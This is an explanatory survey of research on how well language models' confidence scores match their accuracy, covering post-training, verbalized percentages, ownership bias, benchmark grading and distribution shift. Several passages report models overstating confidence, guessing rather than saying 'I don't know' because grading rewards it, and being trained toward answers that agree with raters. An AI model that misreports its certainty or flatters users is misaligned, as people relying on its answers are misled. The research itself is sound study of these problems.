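In a more direct test of the theory, the researchers trained small add-ons for Qwen2.5 base models to predict the distribution of the model's final answers from the question alone. Where the add-on predicted this distribution well, the model tended to be well calibrated. The test covered one model family and one dataset.

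### What post-training does to the scores

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model on example responses and still uses log loss. Many developers then use direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of a preferred response relative to a rejected one, or reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of responses that earn a reward. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was less well calibrated after post-training, but Müller and colleagues note that OpenAI did not analyse how the distribution of scores had changed.

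*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) measured the effect on MMLU, a set of four-option questions from 57 subjects. The study compared each base model with its instruction-tuned version, which it tested with and without the chat template, the markup that separates the user's messages from the model's. It calculated confidence from the probabilities of the letters A to D.

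| Model | ECE, base | ECE, tuned, no template | ECE, tuned, with template | Error rate, tuned, with template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

On average, post-training raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points and the ECE by 13.1 points. The chat template added another 2.7 points to the ECE, so most of the increase comes from the changed weights. The last two columns also indicate how extreme the scores became. In both Gemma models, the ECE is within a percentage point of the error rate, as it is when nearly every score is 1. In the larger Llama model, the ECE is only about half the error rate.

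Müller and colleagues had language models answer multiple-choice questions from four datasets with a single letter, and examined how the models distributed probability among the letters. Many instruction-tuned models put nearly all the probability on one letter for almost every question, a pattern the researchers call polarization. Mistral's models were an exception. The expected calibration error (ECE) was much higher for arithmetic and expert-level science than for questions that mainly require recall.

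Mistral's models follow the same pattern when they answer in their own words. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) put 22,267 factual questions to five pairs of base and tuned models, two of them from Mistral. It measured confidence as the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities. The table uses the paper's counts of right and wrong answers that scored at least 0.95.

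| Model | Base: answers at 0.95 or more | Share right | Tuned: answers at 0.95 or more | Share right | ECE, base | ECE, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 2,475 | 96% | 5,499 | 75% | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 1,746 | 97% | 5,326 | 89% | 0.02 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,444 | 97% | 5,592 | 89% | 0.02 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,935 | 97% | 6,908 | 74% | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| Qwen3-14B | 2,831 | 96% | 8,788 | 77% | 0.07 | 0.37 |

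The base models seldom gave scores of 0.95 or more, but when they did, they were right about as often as the scores implied. The tuned models gave such scores two to four times as often and had 10 to 35 times as many wrong answers in this range. Polarization and overconfidence are separate problems, since the tuned Mistral models' scores were much too high but still varied, with about a quarter of their answers scoring 0.95 or more.

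The factors of 10 to 35 overstate the effect of the changed weights, because the base and tuned models also had different prompts. With identical prompts, the tuned versions of three models gave 4, 6 and 14 times as many wrong answers with scores of 0.95 or more as their base versions. Huang and colleagues conclude that the weights account for most of the increase, but their counts do not support this well. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, such errors rose from 18 in the base version to 637 in the tuned version with the chat template, but only to 108 without it. The counts for tuned Qwen3-8B also differ between the two experiments (1,768 and 924), so the exact multiples are not very reliable.

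The chat template had a much smaller effect in the multiple-choice tests. It may matter more for free text because it also changes how a model words its answers. For instance, if a model repeats part of the question, the copied words are likely to have high probabilities and raise the average.

### Measurements after each stage of training

The developers of OLMo-2 released a version of the model from each stage of its training, so researchers can see at which stage the distribution narrows. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked each version to make random choices with stated probabilities, such as 70% for A and 30% for B. They repeated each request 200 times and measured the total variation distance between the observed frequencies and the requested probabilities, which is half the sum of their absolute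 differences. A model that always picks A in this example has a distance of (0.3 + 0.3)/2 = 0.3.

| OLMo-2 version | Average distance from the requested distribution |
|---|---|
| Base | 0.236 |
| After SFT | 0.321 |
| After DPO | 0.411 |
| After reinforcement learning with checkable answers | 0.442 |

The distance grew at every stage. It measures how strongly the model's choices concentrate on one option, not calibration error, since a random choice has no right answer. In an extreme case, GPT-4o returned 42 in 78% of calls when Jang and colleagues asked it for a random whole number from 1 to 100.

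Two further experiments suggest that instruction tuning, rather than additional training alone, causes the collapse. Qwen2.5-Coder, which had ordinary training on trillions of extra tokens, had a distance of 0.168, slightly better than its base model's 0.203. The instruction-tuned version of that base model had a distance of 0.540. The researchers also took the difference between the tuned and base weights and added varying amounts of it to the base model. As they added more, the average probability of the most likely answer rose from 0.40 to 0.55 in OLMo-2 and from 0.59 to 0.95 in Qwen2.5.

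SFT accounts for much of the increase in OLMo-2, although it uses log loss. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, also observed that SFT broadly raises the probabilities of the training tokens. In a similar series of Mistral-7B versions, however, *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* found that the SFT version was still fairly well calibrated and the DPO version was not. These results are compatible because a narrower distribution makes a model worse at random choices, but its scores for factual answers are too high only if they exceed its accuracy.

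### Proposed causes

One likely cause is that rewards, unlike log loss, do not penalize exaggeration. Suppose that one answer to an ambiguous question earns a reward of 1 in 60% of cases and another earns it in 40%. A model that gives the first answer with probability q earns an average reward of

0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

which is highest at q = 1. Log loss would be lowest at q = 0.6. Many training methods add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which stops q short of 1. If q starts at 0.6 and the usual penalty, based on relative entropy, has a weight of 0.1, the best value is 0.92.

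Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues summarize two 2025 studies of related effects. Xiao and colleagues attribute miscalibration to "preference collapse", in which training on human preferences concentrates probability on one answer, leaving little for alternatives that may be correct. Leng and colleagues found that reward models, which rate responses during reinforcement learning, often rate confident responses higher whether or not they are right. A reward model's input is text, not token probabilities, so this bias most directly encourages confident wording. It is less clear how much it raises the probability of the answer itself.

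Another proposed cause is the way softmax redistributes probability when reinforcement learning makes unrewarded responses less likely. Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *SPS* that most of the freed probability can go to whichever response is already dominant, rather than to better alternatives. They call this the squeezing effect.

Reversing the sign of the log-loss gradient given earlier shows how this works. One training step against option k lowers its logit in proportion to 1 − p(k) and raises each other option's logit in proportion to that option's probability. The most likely of the other options therefore gets the largest increase. The table shows one large step (step size 1) against option C in two invented cases.

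| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even distribution, before | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| After penalizing C | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| Skewed distribution, before | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| After penalizing C | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.003 |

In the even case, A and B share the probability that C loses. In the skewed case, B loses half its probability even though the penalty was applied to C. The calculation treats the logits as independent, but in a real network they depend on shared weights.

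Huo and colleagues measured the variety of answers, not calibration. As they trained a model on mathematics problems with reinforcement learning, they repeatedly checked the share of contest problems it solved at least once in 128 attempts. This share did not rise steadily with training. A modified method that counteracts squeezing increased it, by ten percentage points in one case. This is reasonable evidence that squeezing happens and limits variety, but it doesn't show how much of the overconfidence comes from squeezing. Reinforcement learning also leaves much of the distribution unchanged. When Wang and colleagues applied it to Qwen3-14B, about 87% of the positions with the highest entropy were the same before and after.

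The evidence for DPO is more direct. Its loss keeps falling as the preferred response pulls further ahead of the rejected one, much as log loss keeps falling after a network gets every training example right. Huang and colleagues changed the loss to limit this lead when the model is uncertain. In training runs with several passes through the data, the modified loss reduced the number of wrong answers scored at 0.95 or more by up to 35% compared with standard DPO. An unlimited lead therefore seems to be a cause of overconfidence, though about two thirds of these errors remained.

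They also found that in Mistral-7B, a wrong answer's lead over its closest rival stayed near zero through most of the layers and grew to more than four logits in the last 15%. With only one rival, a lead of four logits gives a probability of 0.98. Confident right answers developed in nearly the same way, so the earlier layers were of little use for detecting errors.

### The final answer after a chain of reasoning

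Reasoning models differ in how they distribute probability over the options in a multiple-choice question. Müller and colleagues found that OpenAI's gpt-oss models and Mistral's Magistral settled on one option early in their reasoning and then gave its letter nearly all the probability. Qwen3 and two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 compared several options at length. These models kept their probability spread across the letters and were about as well calibrated as the base models or better.

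The models split more by developer than by size or design. Müller and colleagues suspect that differences in training explain this, but the developers do not disclose enough about their methods to test it. The evidence on Magistral is weaker than the rest. Its reasoning almost never ended, so the researchers cut it off after 4,096 tokens and added a sentence announcing a one-letter answer.

The newest models in this benchmark appeared in August 2025, and the other comparisons of base and tuned models also use model families from 2025 or earlier, so none includes the leading models of late 2026. Outsiders cannot repeat the comparison for a model if its developer does not release the base version.

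When a model has written out a full solution, a high probability for the final answer often means very little. If the text ends with "18 + 24 = 42, so the answer is", the next token is almost certain to be 42, even if the 18 came from misreading the problem. The score is the probability of the answer given both the question and this particular reasoning. The probability given only the question is an average over all the reasoning the model might have written:

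P(answer | question) = Σ P(reasoning | question) × P(answer | question, reasoning)

Suppose 60% of a model's solutions to a problem lead to 42 and 40% lead to 36, and each solution makes its own answer practically certain. The answer's score is then about 1 every time, although the model reaches 42 in only 60% of its attempts.

This fits the earlier result for Qwen3-8B-Thinking, whose answer tokens had probabilities near 1 on every set of mathematics problems. Therefore, not all Qwen3 models show the spread that Müller and colleagues found in a larger one.

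The reasoning tokens may carry more information than the answer tokens. Ma and colleagues compared the average probability of the answer tokens with the average and the geometric mean over the whole response. Here are the results for three of their five models.

| Model and problems | Accuracy | ECE, answer tokens | ECE, whole response, average | ECE, whole response, geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
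| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 0.82 | 0.166 | 0.053 | 0.117 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSMHard | 0.35 | 0.622 | 0.457 | 0.320 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B, GSM8K | 0.65 | 0.304 | 0.253 | 0.219 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B, GSMHard | 0.32 | 0.637 | 0.588 | 0.556 |
| Qwen3-8B-Thinking, GSM8K | 0.96 | 0.042 | 0.006 | 0.018 |
| Qwen3-8B-Thinking, GSMHard | 0.81 | 0.190 | 0.144 | 0.128 |

Averaging token probabilities over the whole response gave a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than averaging over only the answer tokens in all 15 combinations of model and dataset. The geometric mean had a lower ECE than the answer-token average in 13 of them. It also had a lower ECE than the whole-response average for every model on GSMHard, probably because a few improbable tokens lower a geometric mean more than an arithmetic one.

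However, a lower ECE does not prove that a score is more informative. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy and ECE imply that its whole-response average of token probabilities was between 0.77 and 0.88 on GSM8K and, assuming it exceeded accuracy in every bin, about 0.81 on GSMHard. The average barely changed, even though accuracy fell from 82% to 35%. Much of the low ECE on GSM8K arises because a typical average of token probabilities happens to be close to the model's accuracy there.

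Ma and colleagues provide better evidence in a plot of the average as the responses grew longer. It started the same for right and wrong responses because many open with similar phrases. Later it tended to rise in responses that ended with the right answer and fall in the others. The differences at any one token were small, but they added up.

Whether such an average helps also depends on how the model was trained. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of one instruction-tuned model on the same mathematics problems. One learned from another model's correct solutions (SFT) and one from rewards for right answers (reinforcement learning). The third wrote its own solutions while a stronger model supplied target probabilities for each token (distillation). For each problem, they sampled many solutions and scored each one by how concentrated its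 next-token distributions were on average. They then took the most common answer, either from all the solutions or from only the 10% with the highest scores.

| Version | Accuracy, all solutions | Accuracy, top 10% by score |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| Distillation | 58.5% | 53.5% |

Selecting by confidence helped only the version trained with reinforcement learning. In that version, the scores were uninformative at first and became useful once the reasoning had settled on an approach. In the distilled version, early scores were useful, but later ones could be higher for wrong solutions than for right ones. Averaging over the whole solution mixes the useful scores with the rest. Ranking solutions by the informative part alone and keeping the top 5% raised the reinforcement-learning version's accuracy to 63.5%. The informative part differs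 from model to model, so finding it in a new model requires problems with known answers.

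## Why do language models asked for a percentage seldom give a low one?

Many commercial services hide a model's token probabilities, but anyone can ask the model how sure it is. The probability it writes in reply is its verbalized confidence. Low percentages are rare partly because the model produces this number as it does the rest of its text, so it tends to write the numbers people write. Post-training pushes the numbers higher still, and in many models they change too little between easy and hard questions.

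### A percentage is text

A model may answer "Canberra" with a token probability of 0.70 and then write that it is 95% sure. The two numbers can differ because the model picks "95" from a distribution over possible numbers, which training on log loss fitted to the numbers that follow similar passages in its training text. If people mostly write "90% sure" or "100% sure", even when they turn out to be wrong, a model that predicts their text well will do the same.

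Sampling at a temperature of zero narrows the range further, because the model always writes the most probable number. Suppose it assigns a probability of 40% to 95, 35% to 80 and 25% to 50. The average is 78.5, but the model writes 95 every time.

Models tend to round their stated percentages, which is a clear sign of human habits. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on six sets of questions in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. On one set, 91% of the percentages from ordinary chat models and 61% of those from reasoning models were multiples of five. The researchers could also read the token probabilities of three models, and fewer than 1% of those probabilities were multiples of five.

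### Two early studies

In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) told chat models to "provide your best guess and the probability that it is correct". Other prompts asked for several guesses with a probability for each, or for a phrase such as "almost certain" or "likely". The researchers converted the phrases to numbers using a survey of 123 people, and compared the models' stated scores with the share of ten sampled answers that agreed with the most common one. These are the ECEs for GPT-4 on trivia (TriviaQA), school science (SciQ) and questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA).

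| Confidence score | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of ten samples that agree | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| Percentage, one guess | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Percentage, best of four guesses | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Phrase | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.24 |

Having a model write down four guesses instead of one greatly lowered the ECE on the two harder sets, perhaps because giving some probability to the alternatives leaves less for the first guess. It didn't help GPT-4 tell right answers from wrong ones. On SciQ, a measure of how well its scores ranked the answers was 0.84 with one guess and 0.82 with four.

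In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) got worse results with a similar prompt: "Read the question, provide your answer, and your confidence in this answer." Most of the percentages were between 80% and 100%, and they were usually multiples of five. The average AUROC over eight sets of questions was 0.51 for GPT-3 and 0.63 for GPT-4, so GPT-3's percentages were practically useless for finding errors. Telling a model that it was "a cautious GPT" instead of "a confident GPT" made almost no difference.

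On the arithmetic problems of GSM8K, the percentages changed little even when accuracy rose sharply. GPT-3.5 answered 28% of the problems correctly and had an ECE of 0.66, which implies an average percentage of about 94% if the model was overconfident throughout. When it reasoned step by step, its accuracy rose to 80% and its ECE fell to 0.10, which implies an average of about 90% under the same assumption. Calibration therefore improved because accuracy moved closer to the percentages. GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning gave 100% for every answer and was right 93.6% of the time, for an ECE of 0.064.

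The two studies seem to disagree on whether a verbalized percentage is better than a token probability, but they can both be correct because they made different comparisons. Tian and colleagues concluded that percentages were usually better calibrated than the model's own probabilities, but they estimated those probabilities from ten samples because token probabilities were unavailable for most of the models. They were therefore comparing percentages with answer consistency, mainly by calibration and on factual questions. Xiong and colleagues read GPT-3's token probabilities directly and compared them with percentages, mainly by discrimination and mostly on reasoning tasks. The token probabilities were slightly better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.61 against 0.52 for percentages.

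The studies conflict more directly on answer consistency. Xiong and colleagues scored GPT-3.5's confidence on GSM8K by the consistency of five sampled answers per problem. This gave an AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.55 for stated percentages, and a lower ECE. Arithmetic may suit this method because a wrong calculation can end in many different numbers, whereas a model that has learned a common misconception may repeat it in every sample.

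In a later comparison by Michael and colleagues, the percentages stated by GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models were usually slightly better calibrated than their token probabilities, which tended to be even higher. But the models had reasoned before answering, which often gives the final answer's token a probability near 100%, whether the answer is right or wrong.

### A few favourite numbers

Müller and colleagues asked 12 instruction-tuned and reasoning models to give their confidence as a percentage after long answers to science and mathematics questions, with up to 57,500 answers per model. The models repeatedly gave the same few percentages, most of them high. The instruction-tuned models' percentages had no visible relation to accuracy. The reasoning models' percentages matched accuracy slightly better, especially those from OpenAI's gpt-oss models on the hardest science questions.

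It may be too strong to say that verbalized confidence in general has no relation to accuracy. Müller and colleagues summarized each calibration plot by a correlation that gives every bin the same weight, so a bin with ten answers counts as much as one with ten thousand. Michael and colleagues found a strong positive relation between percentages and accuracy when they combined models and looked at each set of questions. Their questions were shorter, and in one set the wording made the difficulty obvious.

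### Asking whether an answer is true

A related method also asks the model to judge an answer, but takes the confidence score from a token probability. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, gave a model a question and a proposed answer, followed by the options "(A) True" and "(B) False". The probability the model assigns to the first option is called P(True). This avoids the tendency to write round numbers, because the model doesn't write a number.

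Kadavath and colleagues mostly tested base models, with up to 52 billion parameters. P(True) was typically close to 0.5 and poorly calibrated without examples in the prompt, but reasonably calibrated with 20 examples. Judgments of short answers also improved when the prompt listed five of the model's own attempts at the question, a method similar to asking for several guesses.

Müller and colleagues found the opposite skew in instruction-tuned and reasoning models. Many of these models gave P(True) scores close to one, with few intermediate values, and the scores had no meaningful relation to accuracy. The researchers attribute this to the polarization of token probabilities, which affects P(True) because it is itself a token probability.

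Comparing base models with their instruction-tuned versions helps separate the effect of post-training from that of ordinary text. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked six such pairs of models for their confidence in every option of four-option MMLU questions. The average ECE for P(True) was 0.10 in the base models and 0.29 in the tuned ones, while for percentages it was 0.39 and 0.61. Three quarters of the options were wrong, so errors this large must come mainly from numbers that were too high. Post-training made both scores worse, but the base models' percentages were already far too high even though their P(True) was fairly accurate. The tendency to write high percentages therefore seems to begin with ordinary text.

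### Higher confidence in the model's own answers

The tuned models also gave higher scores to answers presented as their own, a difference Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues called an "ownership bias". They put each of a question's four options either in the model's earlier turn of the conversation or in the user's message, then asked the model how likely that answer was to be correct. The table shows how much higher the scores and the ECE were when the answer appeared as the model's own.

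| Method | Six open models: confidence | Six open models: ECE | GPT-5.2: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | +15.8 points | +0.10 | +7.6 points |
| Percentage | +18.1 points | +0.18 | +11.2 points |
| Phrase from "very low" to "very high" | +26.8 points | +0.26 | +22.2 points |

The gap varied widely between models. For percentages, it was 35 points in the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 and 1.5 points in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The bias also appeared on arithmetic problems, on TruthfulQA and on MMLU questions without listed options, though the average gaps were mostly smaller on these tasks.

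Language models tend to agree with their users, so one might have expected the opposite result. The researchers suggest that the models implicitly treat an answer in their own turn as one they would have given only if they were confident. That inference would be sensible if the model had chosen the answer, but in this experiment the researchers inserted the answers, including options that the model might almost never have picked.

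The percentage prompts also differed in wording, with one asking about "your answer" and the other about "the answer", so the experiment does not fully separate the effect of position from that of the pronoun. The distinction matters little to a user, because a normal follow-up question has both features.

Presenting the answer as the user's reduces overconfidence but does not remove it. Exactly one of the four options is correct, so the confidences in the four should add up to 100%. Depending on the method, they totalled between 198% and 315% on average when the answers appeared as the model's own, and between 135% and 243% when they appeared as the user's. The scores of right and wrong answers overlapped heavily in both cases.

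In another test of this kind, the size of the problem varied between models. Michael and colleagues showed 11 models ready-made answers, told them that the answers were their own, and asked for a probability. About 52% of the answers were right. Claude Sonnet 4 gave an average of 96% and OpenAI's o3 an average of 54%. The test had no version that attributed the answers to a user, so it does not measure ownership bias itself.

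### Too high on hard questions, too low on easy ones

Michael and colleagues found that models were overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on some easy ones. Over all the tests, their average confidence was 88% and their accuracy was 79%. On logic problems from a law school entrance test, GPT-4o had an average confidence of 86% but was right 36% of the time. On reading questions from the SAT, a college entrance test, its average confidence was 79% and it was right 93% of the time. Psychologists have known about this pattern in people since the 1970s and call it the hard–easy effect.

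This pattern appears whenever confidence changes less than accuracy does. The table compares two invented models, one that always writes 80% and one that raises its percentage by half a point for each one-point rise in accuracy.

| Share right | Always 80%: gap | Half-adjusting model: confidence | Half-adjusting model: gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | +60 | 50% | +30 |
| 50% | +30 | 65% | +15 |
| 80% | 0 | 80% | 0 |
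| 95% | −15 | 87.5% | −7.5 |

Neither model has a separate tendency to doubt itself on easy questions. More generally, if confidence is *a* + *b* × accuracy, the gap between them is

confidence − accuracy = *a* − (1 − *b*) × accuracy

If *b* is less than 1, the gap shrinks as accuracy rises and becomes negative once accuracy exceeds *a*/(1 − *b*). Such a model's average overconfidence therefore depends on the mix of questions, and a test with only easy questions could make it look underconfident.

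Michael and colleagues created LifeEval to measure the effect while keeping the kind of question the same. A typical question is how old an American man who has reached 25 will be when he dies. The model gives an age and the probability that this age is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers calculated the true probability from official US life tables, so they did not have to estimate accuracy from a limited number of right and wrong answers.

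When guesses had to be within one year, the models gave an average probability of 34.2%, but the true probability was 9.6%. When guesses had to be within 20 years, they gave 80.5%, and the true probability was 92.0%. The true probability rose by 82 points between the two cases and the models' average by only 46, so *b* is about 0.56. A straight line through the two points crosses from overconfidence to underconfidence at an accuracy of about 66%.

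The models differed greatly in how much they adjusted their confidence for difficulty. The last column below shows how strongly overconfidence rose with difficulty. A value of 0 means that confidence fell in step with rising difficulty, and 1 means that confidence hardly changed.

| Model | Average confidence | Average true probability | Hard–easy slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3 | 80% | 53% | 1.00 |
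| Llama 3.1 70B | 72% | 54% | 0.87 |
| GPT-4o | 60% | 55% | 0.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50% | 54% | 0.33 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 53% | 55% | 0.18 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57% | 54% | 0.05 |

The bottom three are reasoning models. Across all models in the study, the average slope was 0.17 for reasoning models and 0.73 for the others. Some of this advantage may come from memory, because the life tables are public. Another language model, acting as a judge, found strong signs of specific table values in 71.5% of DeepSeek-R1's responses but in fewer than 1% of those from the two Claude Sonnet models. Memory cannot explain the whole difference, because the Sonnet models also adjusted much better than most of the chat models.

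LifeEval also shows that models can give low percentages. Their average of 34% was still far too high, but it was low compared with most of the figures above. A question that requires a guess accurate to within one year is obviously hard, but a question about an obscure fact often doesn't look hard, so a model may have to detect its own lack of knowledge to lower its percentage.

None of these studies tested a model newer than GPT-5.2.

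### Do tests reward confident guessing?

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual way of grading models encourages them to guess. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". An answer with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, so even a wild guess scores more on average than "I don't know". Of ten prominent benchmarks the researchers examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit.

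When asked for Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Each response looked like a known fact, but the disagreement between them showed that the model was uncertain.

Kalai and colleagues propose that each test question should state a confidence target *t* and that a wrong answer should cost *t*/(1 − *t*) points. The expected score for answering is then

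*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. The penalty is 1 point for a target of 0.5, 3 points for 0.75 and 9 points for 0.9. (The paper gives 2 points for 0.75, which does not fit its own formula.)

Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly and are unsure about the other 40. One writes "I don't know" for those 40, while the other guesses and gets four right. Under ordinary grading, the guesser wins by 64 points to 60. With a target of 0.75, each error subtracts three points, so the guesser's 36 errors bring its score down to −44, while the other model still scores 60.

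Such targets would also allow a test of calibration in which the model states no percentage, so a preference for numbers such as 95% would not affect the result. A tester could repeat the questions with targets of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. A well-calibrated model should decline more questions as the target rises, and more than 90% of the answers it gives at the 0.9 target should be right.

The argument explains unhedged answers better than it explains high percentages. Ordinary grading ignores any percentage beside an answer, so an answer gets the same score whether the model attaches 95% or 40%. Grading may still raise the percentages indirectly, if training on such tests produces assertive answers and the model then writes a percentage that matches their tone. Kalai and colleagues support their case with proofs and a survey of benchmarks. They do not report an experiment that trains the same model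 under both grading schemes, so it is unknown how much of the overconfidence comes from grading.

They also give a separate reason why base models make errors at all. Some facts follow no pattern, so a model can learn them only by memorizing them. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the theory predicts that a base model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The model could still be well calibrated, since it could spread its probability over many dates. But if ordinary grading led it to guess, the user would see only one date and not that spread.

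*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), which presents a questionnaire on how reliable people find language models, gives two explanations besides this one. The first is a proof that no language model can avoid false answers on every possible input. This does not rule out the remedy of Kalai and colleagues because, as they note, a model can avoid errors by answering "I don't know". The second is that post-training rewards responses that human raters like, and raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them. This is a stronger challenge to the remedy, because changing the benchmarks would not remove that incentive.

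## What happens to confidence scores when the data change or an attacker interferes?

How well a predictor is calibrated depends on the data it is given. When the data change, a network usually makes more errors, but its confidence scores don't fall enough to reflect them. Malware studies and image tests both show this, and in some of them low scores hardly help to tell wrong predictions from right ones any more. An attacker who controls the input can even make wrong predictions score higher than right ones.

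### Why calibration holds only for the data that someone checked

A single score usually covers several situations that the network does not distinguish. Suppose that 75% of the guesses scored 0.90 come from automated scans, where 98% are right, and 25% come from manual intrusions, where 66% are right. The overall accuracy is 0.75 × 0.98 + 0.25 × 0.66 = 0.90, so the score is calibrated. If manual intrusions grow to 75% of these cases, the overall accuracy drops to 0.74, even though the network and its accuracy in each situation have not changed.

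A network that scored the scans at 0.98 and the intrusions at 0.66 would have stayed calibrated, but even that network would lose its calibration if attackers began to act differently within one of the situations. In *Transcending Transcend*, Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020) distinguish three kinds of change. Covariate shift is a change in how often each kind of input occurs, label shift is a change in how common each outcome is, and concept drift is a change in which outcome goes with a given input. They add that working out how many errors each one causes can be extremely difficult, so security researchers tend to call all three concept drift.

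### Calibration error under growing distortion

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) trained image networks on clean photographs and tested them on photographs with 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths each. They knew the right answers, so they could measure accuracy and ECE for all 80 combinations of distortion and strength. They did this for single networks and for the averaged probabilities of ten networks trained from different random starting points.

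| Images and predictor | ECE, lower quartile | ECE, median | ECE, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, one network | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.288 |
| CIFAR-10, ten networks averaged | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.110 |
| ImageNet, one network | 0.057 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| ImageNet, ten networks averaged | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the distortion grew, whichever method the researchers used. Good calibration on clean images did not reliably predict good calibration on distorted ones, and corrections fitted on clean images lost much of their benefit. Averaging the scores of several networks worked best on these photographs, probably because networks that make similar predictions for familiar images often make different ones for strange images. If three of five networks give 0.98 to "cat" and two give 0.98 to "dog", the average for "cat" is only about 0.6.

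*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) later found the same pattern when it compared average scores with accuracy on many altered datasets. For a network of a different design, the average gap between the two was 25 percentage points on distorted ImageNet photographs and 18 points on newly collected versions of ImageNet. A simple correction fitted on the original data reduced the gaps to 9 and 6 points.

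### Why many networks grow more confident far from their training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a very common type of network gives high confidence scores to inputs unlike anything in its training data if those inputs are extreme enough.

A ReLU is a unit that passes on positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Each unit is therefore either on or off for a given input. As long as no unit switches, the whole network reduces to a formula in which each logit is a weighted sum of the input numbers plus a constant:

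z(k) = v(k) · x + a(k)

The space of possible inputs splits into a finite number of flat-sided regions, each with its own weights v and constants a. Multiplying any input x by a growing factor α moves it away from zero in a straight line. Each region is convex, meaning it contains the whole segment between any two of its points, so the line can never return to a region it has left. Since there are finitely many regions, the line eventually stays in one.

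In that last region, the gap between two logits is

z(k) − z(r) = α × [v(k) − v(r)] · x + a(k) − a(r)

Unless the weights of the two classes are identical, one class almost always has a higher logit, and its lead grows linearly with α. If there are only two classes and the lead is 0.5α + 0.2, the score is 0.67 at α = 1, 0.995 at α = 10 and 0.99996 at α = 20. The score approaches 1 even though the input looks less and less like the training data. Dividing the logits by a constant slows this but doesn't prevent it. Not all classifiers behave this way. Hein and colleagues also proved that networks based on the distance to stored training examples give nearly equal probabilities to all classes far from those examples.

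Real images cannot move infinitely far away, because pixel values have a minimum and a maximum. On ordinary unfamiliar images, the scores fell, but not by much. A network trained on CIFAR-10 averaged 0.95 on its own test photographs, 0.80 on pictures of house numbers, which belong to none of its ten classes, and 0.83 on smoothed random noise. When the researchers searched for variants of the noise with high scores, the average rose to 1.00.

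They could largely prevent this by also training the network on such noise and penalizing confident guesses about it. The average score on noise found by search fell to 0.11, close to the minimum of 0.10 for ten classes, and the error rate on normal photographs did not rise. However, the theorem still applied to the retrained network. Its score typically reached 99.9% when random noise was multiplied by 45, while the ordinary network needed a factor of only 8.

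The theorem does not carry over directly to predictors of words or alerts. Their inputs come from a fixed set of items, and the network replaces each item with a learned list of numbers, so nobody can multiply an alert by 20. Recurrent networks with the usual memory cells keep their internal state between −1 and 1, and most transformers rescale theirs before computing the logits, so the logits have an upper limit.

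This limit is too high to offer much protection. In a recurrent network with 128 units, like Tiresias, if the output weights of any two events differed by 0.1 per unit, the largest possible lead would be 12.8. An event that led all 4,494 others by that much would have a score of 1/(1 + 4,494 × e⁻¹²·⁸) = 0.988.

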